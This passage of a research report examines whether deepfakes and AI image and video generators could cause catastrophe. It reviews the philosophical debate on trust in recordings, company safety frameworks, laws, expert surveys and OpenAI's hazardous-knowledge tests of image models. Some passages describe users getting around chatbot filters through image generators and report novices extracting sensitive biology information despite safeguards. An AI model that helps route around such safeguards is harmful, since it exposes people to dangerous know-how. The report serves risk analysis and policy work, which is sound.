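The weakest part of the argument is that it treats all "such videos" as one group. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, objects that fakes need not make every video less trustworthy. If half of all anonymous clips are fake but only 1% of those from a careful newspaper are, the newspaper's readers can judge its clips by the 1% rate. Much then depends on whether viewers know where a clip came from and which sources to trust. This would be little help to a bystander who films a massacre in a country with no free press, because the video would start out in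 the group with the highest share of fakes.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the problem of doubt its best-known name, the "liar's dividend". In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they wrote that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, some wrongdoers will dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes to "escape accountability for their actions". They included this in a long list of possible harms to society, alongside manipulated elections and damage to international relations.

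The liar can benefit even if nobody makes a fake, because the benefit depends on the share of videos that the audience believes to be fake, whatever the true share is. In the table, a guilty politician who persuades loyal supporters that half of all such videos are fabricated cuts their belief that the bribe happened from 90% to 8%. Public warnings about deepfakes, including accurate ones, could therefore increase the liar's dividend.

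Doubt about a real video can have serious effects even when no guilty person benefits from it. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents said the video was a deepfake and Bongo was dead. Rini reports that the video was probably genuine and that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, reply that the dividend doesn't depend on the technology. By November 2017, just before deepfakes became widely known, Trump was questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, on which he boasted of groping women. Simon and colleagues accept that there is limited evidence that dismissing damaging material as fake can work for politicians, a claim researchers have since tested in experiments. But they think its success depends mainly on partisanship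 and how far people already trust the person making the denial.

The Bayes example suggests that they are about half right. Prior opinion almost entirely determines the conclusion in the 50% column but has fairly little effect in the 1% column. Partisanship sways belief only when the evidence is weak, and fakes that are cheap to make can weaken the evidence.

### Trust as a social practice

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that Rini starts from a mistaken view of video. On her account, watching a recording is a bit like seeing the event yourself, and deepfakes would reduce it to hearsay. He compares a recording to a thermometer. Anyone who reads a thermometer relies on strangers to have designed and maintained it properly, just as anyone who believes a news clip relies on the norms of the people who film, edit and publish it.

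Those norms were never perfect. Before deepfakes, people already cut videos misleadingly, changed their speed and posted old footage as new. On this view, deepfakes only make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable. Habgood-Coote also says that Fallis's effect is "merely quantitative" and so doesn't support the idea that people are losing touch with a common reality. But the difference between 1% and 50% of videos being fake is also merely quantitative, and it affects whether a video can settle an argument.

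He is more persuasive on history. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold supposed photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, Eugène Appert sold fake pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had briefly held the city. Appert made them by photographing actors in posed scenes and pasting on photographs of real communards' heads. Some supposed footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. That year, an editor of a photography magazine remarked that everybody faked.

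Newspapers reduced fabrication mostly by changing their habits. Reporters in the 1880s routinely invented colourful details, and "faking" was a neutral name for the technique. By the late 1890s they had made the word an insult, as part of an effort to be taken seriously as a profession. Press photographers later did the same. The change was slow and incomplete, and one New York tabloid was still printing composite pictures of scandals around 1930. Habgood-Coote concludes that anyone who thinks deepfakes make video worthless as evidence would have to think the same of photography for much of its history.

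This is good evidence that trust can recover, but weaker evidence that it will recover quickly. The photographers who reformed could have lost their jobs and reputations, but someone using an open-weight model anonymously doesn't face those risks. Habgood-Coote suggests taking down open-source deepfake tools and banning the forums that share them, but people would keep the copies they already have. His remarks about the quality of deepfakes are also out of date. In 2022 he could fairly point to a fake of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on its neck, but today's generators rarely make such obvious mistakes.

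### Snakes, flowers and forgers

Atencia-Linares and Artiga reply to Fallis by comparing photographs to animal signals. Harmless milk snakes have stripes like those of venomous coral snakes, and predators avoid both. The mimics make the stripes a less reliable sign of venom, but the signal still works as long as something limits cheating. In animals this may be a shared interest in honesty, a physical obstacle to faking, the resources faking takes, or punishment. They argue that photography has versions of all four. For instance, most people who take and look at pictures want accurate ones, and a photojournalist who doctors an image can expect severe sanctions.

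Their argument depended quite heavily on deepfakes being harder to make than honest photographs. In 2022 a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skill, a lot of footage and considerable time, while a child could take an honest photograph. They conceded that images might stop being a reliable signal if honest and dishonest ones ever became equally easy to make. This has more or less happened for short clips, since typing a prompt is no harder than filming something. Shared interest and punishment still encourage honesty, but trust in recordings now has to depend more on them.

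Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that forgery is self-limiting, because forgers profit only while people still believe videos, and too many fakes would end that belief. Similarly, a milk snake's stripes protect it only while predators still fear the coral snakes it resembles. The argument is reasonable for fraudsters, who want their victims to be trusting. It doesn't apply to a government that aims to make its citizens believe nothing, a tactic that Rini says authoritarians already use with fake news.

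Their last point is that trust in video should depend on the stakes. A bee can keep visiting flowers even if most are empty, but a few carnivorous flowers could be enough to make it stop. Likewise, people can sensibly go on believing cat videos when most are fake, because a mistake about a cat does no harm. So people should stop relying on video first where mistakes do serious harm. That caution would be useful in a general who sees apparent footage of an attack, but it would be bad for accountability, because deciding whether a president committed a crime is also a high-stakes judgement.

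### Demand and distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier mainly address a different fear, that generative AI will flood the public with falsehood. They accept that it makes misinformation cheaper to produce. Their claim is that production was never the constraint:

1. False stories are already abundant, cheap and free to read, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them.
2. Consumption is concentrated in a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. They seek out misinformation, and they already find plenty.
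3. Attention is finite, so most new material goes unseen. Reaching people costs more than making something to show them.
4. Extra supply should therefore add little to what people actually see and believe.

They make a similar argument about quality. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it increased the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation. They are also not very worried about personalised fakes, because targeted political advertising has small effects on most people.

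These points are a strong argument against predictions of mass persuasion, at least in the wealthy democracies that supplied most of the evidence. Its proponents acknowledge that they can't rule out worse effects elsewhere, which would include Gabon. The point about distribution is somewhat dated. In 2023 the tools for making and spreading fakes were mostly separate, but OpenAI's Sora app and Meta's Vibes each combine a generator with a recommendation feed.

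A bigger limitation is that average misinformation consumption is a poor measure of the problem Rini describes. A society might need a recording like the Nixon tape only once in a generation. Its citizens could consume almost no misinformation in a normal week and still disagree about that tape when it appeared.

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, a later review by Simon and Altay (2025), found that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. This supports their earlier argument about persuasion. But an election campaign is too short to test whether officials become less honest over ten years because they no longer fear being recorded. Rini wrote in 2020 that she was thinking perhaps five or ten years ahead, so the period her forecast refers to has only recently arrived.

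### From doubt to catastrophe

Most of these writers are concerned with knowledge and democracy, so a further argument is needed to connect their worries to catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a framework for one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She uses the term "decisive" for the conventional picture of AI catastrophe, in which a superhuman AI does something overwhelming and humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes a series of events that only add up to something bad, which would rule out a slow loss of trust.

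Kasirzadeh argues that this overlooks accumulative catastrophes, in which smaller harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems could build up until they pass a critical threshold. She writes about the fate of humanity, which is a higher bar than one country's lasting loss of self-government, but her argument also applies to a catastrophe that accumulates on a national scale.

Her distinction makes room for such an outcome without showing that fake video leads there. It isn't obvious where the threshold would be. Fallis's ratio falls smoothly as fakes multiply, and Rini doesn't name a level of distrust at which institutions give way. For weakened recordings to end in catastrophe, all of the following would probably have to happen:

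1. **Convincing fakes become cheap and common.** For short clips this is an observation and needs no argument.
2. **A typical recording carries less information.** Fallis argues for this, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept it. They disagree about how much it matters.
3. **People come to doubt sound recordings as well as fake ones.** Rini argues for this. Sorell and Habgood-Coote give reasons to think that people could go on trusting good sources, and experiments can partly settle the matter.
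4. **Powerful people lie more, because they no longer fear exposure.** Rini argues for this too, from a handful of cases, and calls her claims about consequences "speculative and somewhat vague".
5. **Other checks fail to fill the gap.** This is largely an assumption. Sorell objects that recordings are not the only backstop, and Nixon also had to contend with witnesses, journalists, prosecutors and Congress. Courts have long accepted letters, which anyone can forge, by asking who found them, who kept them and who will swear to them.
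6. **The society cannot repair the damage.** This is also an assumption, and without it the result is a serious harm but not a catastrophe.

The last link looks weak at first sight, because several countries had working parliaments and courts before the oldest known sound recording (1857) and the oldest surviving film (1888). Rini anticipates this objection and argues that nobody alive has practised living without recordings, and that nineteenth-century habits may not work with instant global communication. She also notes that those habits were worse for people whom the powerful tended to disbelieve, and that phone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans confront a sceptical public. These are good reasons to expect a painful transition, and perhaps a lasting injustice, but they don't show that a whole society would permanently lose the ability to govern itself.

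The damage would most plausibly become permanent if somebody exploited the confusion. A leader who survives a scandal because half the country thinks the tape is fake could use the extra years in office to take control of the courts, the press and the electoral commission. Better recordings wouldn't help much after that, because nobody with the power to act on them would be independent. Leaders took over such institutions many times in the twentieth century without deepfakes, so generative media adds to the risk only as far as the extra doubt improves a leader's chances.

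## How company frameworks, laws and expert surveys classify the risk

Most official definitions of catastrophe focus on weapons, hacking and AI systems that escape human control, and would not cover a slow loss of trust in recordings. The classification matters because companies usually promise to test for dangers they class as catastrophic and to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards. Other dangers fall under ordinary content rules.

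AI companies wrote the first of these definitions in safety frameworks, which describe what abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. These frameworks later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

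OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would have reached the top danger level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

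Version 2 defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger must also meet five criteria before OpenAI will track it. The company doesn't specify which of them persuasion fails, but they are easy enough to try out on fake media:

1. **Plausible.** There has to be a causal path from the model to severe harm. A fake order that starts a war is one, however unlikely.
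2. **Measurable.** A test has to track the danger closely. Researchers can measure whether a clip changes volunteers' opinions, but not whether a general would fire missiles because of it.
3. **Severe.** A war passes easily. Even a spectacular fraud doesn't.
4. **Net new.** The outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of person. Fake video passes on cost and skill, since an amateur could not then have made a realistic clip in minutes.
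5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** A war passes again. A gradual loss of trust passes only if no feasible measure could repair it, which is hard to show.

On this reading, a sudden crisis fails to qualify mainly because nobody knows how to test for it. That is an understandable reason to leave it out of a testing programme, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

OpenAI gave a different reason, arguing that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria. It said it would deal with them by other means, such as investigating influence operations and supporting state laws on provenance. Its announcement of the change, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also mentions limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

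The risk does need a response from the whole of society, but that doesn't justify the decision, because pandemics need one too and OpenAI still tracks biological risk. The framework even commits the company to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the top level of biological risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that the update split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument about persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society had to provide much of the answer but thought OpenAI was still responsible for addressing the risk. He also put the question to OpenAI's o3 model, and its answer was to restore persuasion at least as a "research category".

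OpenAI created research categories for dangers that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. One covers nuclear weapons, even though the company concedes that nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. Persuasion would have fitted naturally in a research category, so o3's suggestion was sensible, although an AI model's assessment of its maker's policy is weak evidence.

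Image models can still come under the framework because of the technical information in their images. OpenAI treats a model as having high capability in biology if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with a novice who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. An image model could therefore reach this level by producing an accurate laboratory diagram. The content rules would cover a perfect imitation of a president.

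### How manipulation came back

A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Its threshold is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. One of its four risk categories is "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

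The manipulation category has little detail so far. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It has no separate tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on networks of accounts that a laboratory test can't reproduce, but it would be much less useful against a fake that starts a crisis within an hour.

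The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks specific to their models. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, built a template framework based on the code that covers the same four risks.

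Other companies' documents changed in the same direction. xAI (2025) divided the risks from its Grok models into malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI (2026) listed harmful manipulation as a separate domain and cited the EU code as the model for its categories.

Anthropic's two frameworks treat manipulation differently. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that sets out the dangers the company prioritizes, has no threshold for manipulation or fake media. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

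Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and sets no numerical threshold. A collapse of trust across many countries might fit that definition. Anthropic has less reason than its rivals to specify whether it does, because its Claude models produce text and synthetic speech but not video.

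Google DeepMind is the main exception to this split between voluntary and legal documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical level for harmful manipulation alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches it if all of the following hold:

- It can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour.
- It does so in particular high-stakes contexts.
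- The change happens over the course of people's interactions with the model.
- The likely result is additional harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

This threshold applies mostly to chatbots because it covers only interactions with the model. A person who watches a fake video of a missile launch is not interacting with the model that made it. Google could therefore improve its video generator indefinitely without approaching the threshold, unless the same system also learned to manipulate people in conversation.

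Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It recommends the same security for models that reach this threshold as for models that reach its weapons and cyber thresholds. It argues against stricter security because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. This reasoning fits propaganda, but a faked military order could do harm before anyone had time to respond.

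Meta runs the Vibes feed of AI videos, but its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* doesn't include manipulation. The framework covers catastrophic risks in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta presented the loss-of-control section as new when it announced the update. Manipulation is probably missing partly because Meta declined to sign the EU code in July 2025.

Even a company that did track deepfakes might conclude that its own generator was acceptable because similar ones were already available. Under Google DeepMind's framework, releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI acknowledges this publicly and stays stricter than the rival. Anthropic requires its board and its oversight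 trust to approve any decision that depends heavily on such reasoning. Open-weight video models already compete with the best hosted ones, so almost any host could argue that its own model adds little risk. The total risk could keep growing even if each host were right.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the level at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

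- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Deception is not on the list, although theft includes theft by false pretences. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This marginal-risk test would exempt an infographic that only illustrated a published textbook. The single-incident rule excludes any catastrophe that builds up over separate incidents, however large.

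New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher casualty threshold than California's law, at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, and the same damage threshold of $1 billion. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law and its threshold of 50 people. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

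The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could have serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The code of practice describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. This covers both manipulating voters in an election and deceiving a general with a false alarm on a screen, and the harm need not come from a single incident. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

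All these laws apply only to certain models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if training it took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission acknowledged that image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses than language models, but reasoned that they can still serve many purposes. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk duties if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold, and the Commission can designate other models.

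California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Companies seldom publish this figure for their video models, so it is hard to tell which ones qualify. A stand-alone generator may well fall below the threshold. A generator built into a large language model, as GPT-4o's was, shares the legal status of the whole system. The move from separate image models to general-purpose ones has therefore brought more image generation under these laws, although legislators did not judge image generation itself to be dangerous.

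### A billion-dollar deepfake

Suppose a fraudster uses a hosted video model to make a clip in which the head of a mid-sized bank says the bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank fails, and its owners lose just over $1 billion. Nobody dies, and investigators establish that the clip caused the failure.

The loss is large enough to meet California's threshold, though lawyers might argue over whether a fall in share value is a loss of property. But a person planned the fraud, asked for the clip and posted it, so the case falls outside the definition, which requires the model to act without oversight. The answer would change if an AI agent had made the clip on its own initiative, phoned customers in the banker's voice and taken their savings, because that would look like theft by false pretences with no human in charge.

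| Definition | Size of harm | Would the clip count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No. The loss is at least a hundred times too small |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from one incident | Probably, on size |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale", through interactions with the model | No. Viewers never interact with the model |
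| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | No |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes in three areas | Not as manipulation; possibly as cyber-enabled fraud |
| xAI | Severe or systemic harm in several domains | Arguably, as manipulation |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from one incident | No, unless the model acted without human oversight |
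| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | The same as in California |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | Arguably, since the clip deceived a large population |

Meta's entry is uncertain because its first framework, from 2025, listed widespread economic damage from large-scale scams as a cybersecurity outcome. The EU's classification would also depend on whether the generator was powerful enough to qualify as a systemic-risk model.

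Under this report's test, the bank's failure would not be a catastrophe, because a billion dollars isn't damage on a national scale in any large economy. A fixed sum is easy for a court to apply, but it is a poor measure of national damage. A billion dollars is roughly 0.003% of annual output in the United States and about a twentieth of annual output in Gabon.

The example also shows how the same event can count as a catastrophic risk under one definition and an ordinary crime under another. OpenAI's two thresholds differ at least a hundredfold in monetary terms. Anyone who cites a company or a law as proof that deepfakes are or aren't catastrophic needs to specify which definition they mean.

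### What experts say when asked

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February 2026, is the closest thing to an official scientific view. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It reviews evidence rather than polling experts.

The report classifies fake media under malicious use, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It describes the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. It also concludes that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that its real-world use for manipulation is documented but not widespread. The report does not estimate the chance that these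 harms would become catastrophic.

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2026 treats false information as a much more serious risk. More than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society rated the likely impact of 33 risks on a scale from 1 to 7. "Misinformation and disinformation" ranked second for the next two years and fourth for the next ten. It had topped the two-year ranking in the previous two reports.

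The Forum's category covers false information of every kind, including rumours and doctored articles, so its ranking doesn't show how respondents rated video generators. A separate category, adverse outcomes of AI, ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Most respondents were not specialists in AI or propaganda.

The same survey also asked respondents which one risk was most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, and the answers differed from the severity ranking. Only 7% chose misinformation and disinformation, while 18% chose conflict between states using trade and other economic weapons, and 14% chose armed conflict.

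The best-known survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. The scenario with the highest share of substantial or extreme ratings, 86%, was AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes. The share was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

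About 15% of those invited replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. The survey also predates almost all the tools this report describes. Still, 86% is a large enough majority to conclude that AI researchers as a group took fake media seriously before it was convincing.

The percentages count how many respondents passed a certain level of concern, and people can pass it for quite different reasons, so the results don't show that respondents thought deepfakes more likely than engineered viruses to cause a catastrophe. For example, one danger might be certain to cost fraud victims $10 billion every year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten million people. A sensible respondent could mark both as deserving extreme concern. The fraud would probably get more votes because everyone has heard of a case, even though only the other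 danger could cause mass death.

Rankings lose even more information. If the second-ranked risk scores 4.9 out of 7 and the tenth scores 4.8, their order means very little. If every risk scores below 3, even the top one isn't very worrying. The Forum's respondents also rated impact without a common definition of the event, so one may have pictured a nasty election and another a civil war.

Grace and colleagues did ask for the probability that AI advances would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Researchers could ask an equally specific question about fake media, such as how likely it is that an AI-made video or image will contribute to an event that kills more than 1,000 people before 2036. The answers might be little better than guesses, but researchers could later check them against what happened.

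## Tests of hazardous knowledge and general reasoning in the models

A developer can test a model for hazardous knowledge directly, by prompting it and examining the output. OpenAI did this with two successive image models in 2026, using a different method each time, and the results appear to conflict.

### OpenAI's assessments from Sora to Images 2.5

OpenAI reported no test for catastrophic abilities when it released Sora in December 2024. It wrote in the system card that it had no evidence of significant risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction or autonomy, three of the four categories it then tracked. It based this on the model's design, reasoning that such risks arise when a model can operate computers, draw on scientific knowledge or make decisions by itself, and that a video generator can do none of these. It treated the fourth category, persuasion, as a potential risk because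 people could use Sora for impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (tricking someone into giving away money or access).

A lack of evidence for a danger means little if nobody has looked for it. The design argument was still fairly good for Sora, which only drew what a prompt described, but it is much weaker for a generator that can work out an explanation and then draw it.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) does not assess the model against the company's danger thresholds. Earlier that year, OpenAI had dropped persuasion, the one tracked category that had seemed relevant to video, from its framework. Testers did try to make Sora 2 produce forbidden political persuasion, but they treated it as a breach of the content rules, alongside nudity and gore. OpenAI therefore published less about the catastrophic risks of Sora 2 than about those of the original Sora, although the new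 model's videos were more realistic and could include matching sound.

OpenAI began testing its image models for hazardous knowledge in April 2026, with ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its staff wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to examine the results. The expert judged a limited number of the images accurate enough to potentially help a novice do harm. In response, OpenAI applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high capability in biology, though it did not declare that Images 2.0 had reached that level. It adapted its biological safety policy to images and had its safety model check all inputs and outputs.

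OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, the share of images that worried the expert, or any comparison with what a novice could find through a search engine. One expert's opinion that a picture might help also doesn't demonstrate that it helped anybody. But the company had to decide before release, and wrongly blocking some biology diagrams does far less harm than wrongly allowing a dangerous one.

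The method changed for Images 2.5 in September. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the image model biology and cybersecurity tests written for language models. For each question, the model had to generate an image containing its written reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, by the same criteria it uses for text. Both versions of the model fell below the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

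The cybersecurity test was a change of approach. In April, OpenAI had dismissed both cyber risk and AI self-improvement, arguing that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would make either possible. By September, it applied that argument only to self-improvement.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The methods probably explain most of the difference. Images 2.5 seems unlikely to have less knowledge than Images 2.0, since OpenAI advertises the newer model as better at accurate infographics.

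The expert was looking for dangerous pictures, while the exam measured how often the model was right. Suppose testers try 200 prompts and the model draws an accurate, useful picture for six of them. An expert who sees all 200 pictures will report that the model can potentially help a novice in limited cases. If the model does equally well on an exam, it scores 3%, far below any reasonable pass mark. Both results are correct, and which one matters more depends on whether a novice could pick out the six good pictures. A novice who couldn't might spend months following one of the other 194.

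The exam also tests the model's ability to write legibly. A language model can reason at length before it answers, but Images 2.5 had to fit its reasoning and its answer into one picture. Such systems are known to struggle with small text, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists blurry small print, long paragraphs and page-length text among the model's limitations. A model could therefore have the right information and still fail the question because it ran out of room or garbled a word.

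A diagram is useful because it puts steps in order and shows how parts fit together, not because it contains a single correct answer. A grader who reads only the final answer would give no credit for these qualities. An expert would notice them, but might also overrate a diagram because its layout looks professional.

The two methods also use different standards. The High threshold requires meaningful help to a novice, while an image that is "accurate enough to potentially" help meets a lower standard. OpenAI could have resolved much of this by applying both methods to both models. It published no scores for the September exam, so outsiders can't tell whether Images 2.5 narrowly missed the threshold or fell far short.

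### Where the knowledge comes from

The information in an accurate infographic could come from the image generator's training, a reasoning step that plans the picture, or a web page the system just found. OpenAI didn't specify whether the images that worried its expert came from thinking mode, which reasons and searches, or from the ordinary mode. The source would affect the remedy, because a company can block dangerous searches fairly easily, but removing knowledge from a trained model is much harder.

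Google DeepMind rated the factual accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on harmless infographics. The model scored 1114 with thinking and search switched on and 1074 without them. If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, the version with thinking and search would win about 56% of direct comparisons. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 881, so on the same scale the new model would beat it about 75% of the time even without thinking and search. On this evidence, most of the improvement came from a better underlying model, and thinking and search added a little.

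However, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image isn't purely an image model, because Google built it on its general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a fact comes from the language model or the image model. Developers could still test what the system can do without reasoning and search by running the same hazardous prompts with those features on and off.

### What a picture adds to a chatbot

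General-purpose chatbots can already provide a great deal of information about biology, so the marginal risk of a hazardous diagram is how much more it helps someone than the same information in text would. Trials of text models show how much the text itself helps.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biosecurity-related problems to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with access to chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information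 despite the safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory rather than at a desk. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stood in for the main steps of making a virus. Half were randomly assigned to use chatbots, with the safety classifiers switched off, as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference small enough to be noise. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

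The two trials' results are compatible. Chatbots were very good at answering questions, but that wasn't enough to get most people through weeks of laboratory work. Both trials used models from around the middle of 2025, so today's chatbots may help more.

Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Watching someone do a procedure evidently conveys something that written instructions don't. That is a reason to take video generators seriously, since a future one might demonstrate whatever a user wanted to learn. But the YouTube videos came from people who could do the work. A generated demonstration can look just as fluent while showing the wrong hand movements, and novices would be the least likely to notice the error.

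*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of images with text. It includes 669 requests for images that would be harmful because of what people could do with them, such as instructions for a dangerous act or forged records. Five people rated 100 of the resulting images against text versions of the same content and found the images more useful for every type of harm. The gap was widest for forged evidence and simulated app screens, whose usefulness depends mostly on how they look, and narrower for instructions.

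The ratings measured how useful the images looked. Nobody carried out the instructions in them, so an infographic with clear arrows but a wrong quantity could score well. The pattern is still plausible, since a picture helps a forger a lot and a would-be poisoner somewhat less. Zhu and colleagues also found that generators that followed prompts more faithfully made more usable harmful images, with a correlation of 0.95 across 11 models, so this problem will probably grow as the models improve.

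Image models could add more risk by giving people a way around a chatbot's filters. If a company's chatbot refuses to explain a procedure but its image generator will draw it with labels, a user who couldn't get past the text filter can get everything it was supposed to withhold. The image model's marginal risk is then as large as the risk of an unfiltered chatbot. If both products apply the same policy, the diagram adds only its clarity. The possibility of such a loophole is enough to justify OpenAI's decision to apply its biological rules to images, whichever of its two tests was more accurate.

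Language models are the greater concern for hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published five days before the Images 2.5 card, reports that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is one level above High, and Images 2.5 didn't reach High. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

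### What Google reports

Google DeepMind says its video model Gemini Omni Flash combines Gemini's intelligence with the company's media generators. Such a model might be able to explain hazardous topics in its videos. The model card, published in May 2026, describes content-safety testing, specialist teams' attempts to provoke bad outputs, and an ethics review before release. It reports no results for the critical capability levels in Google's framework for severe risks.

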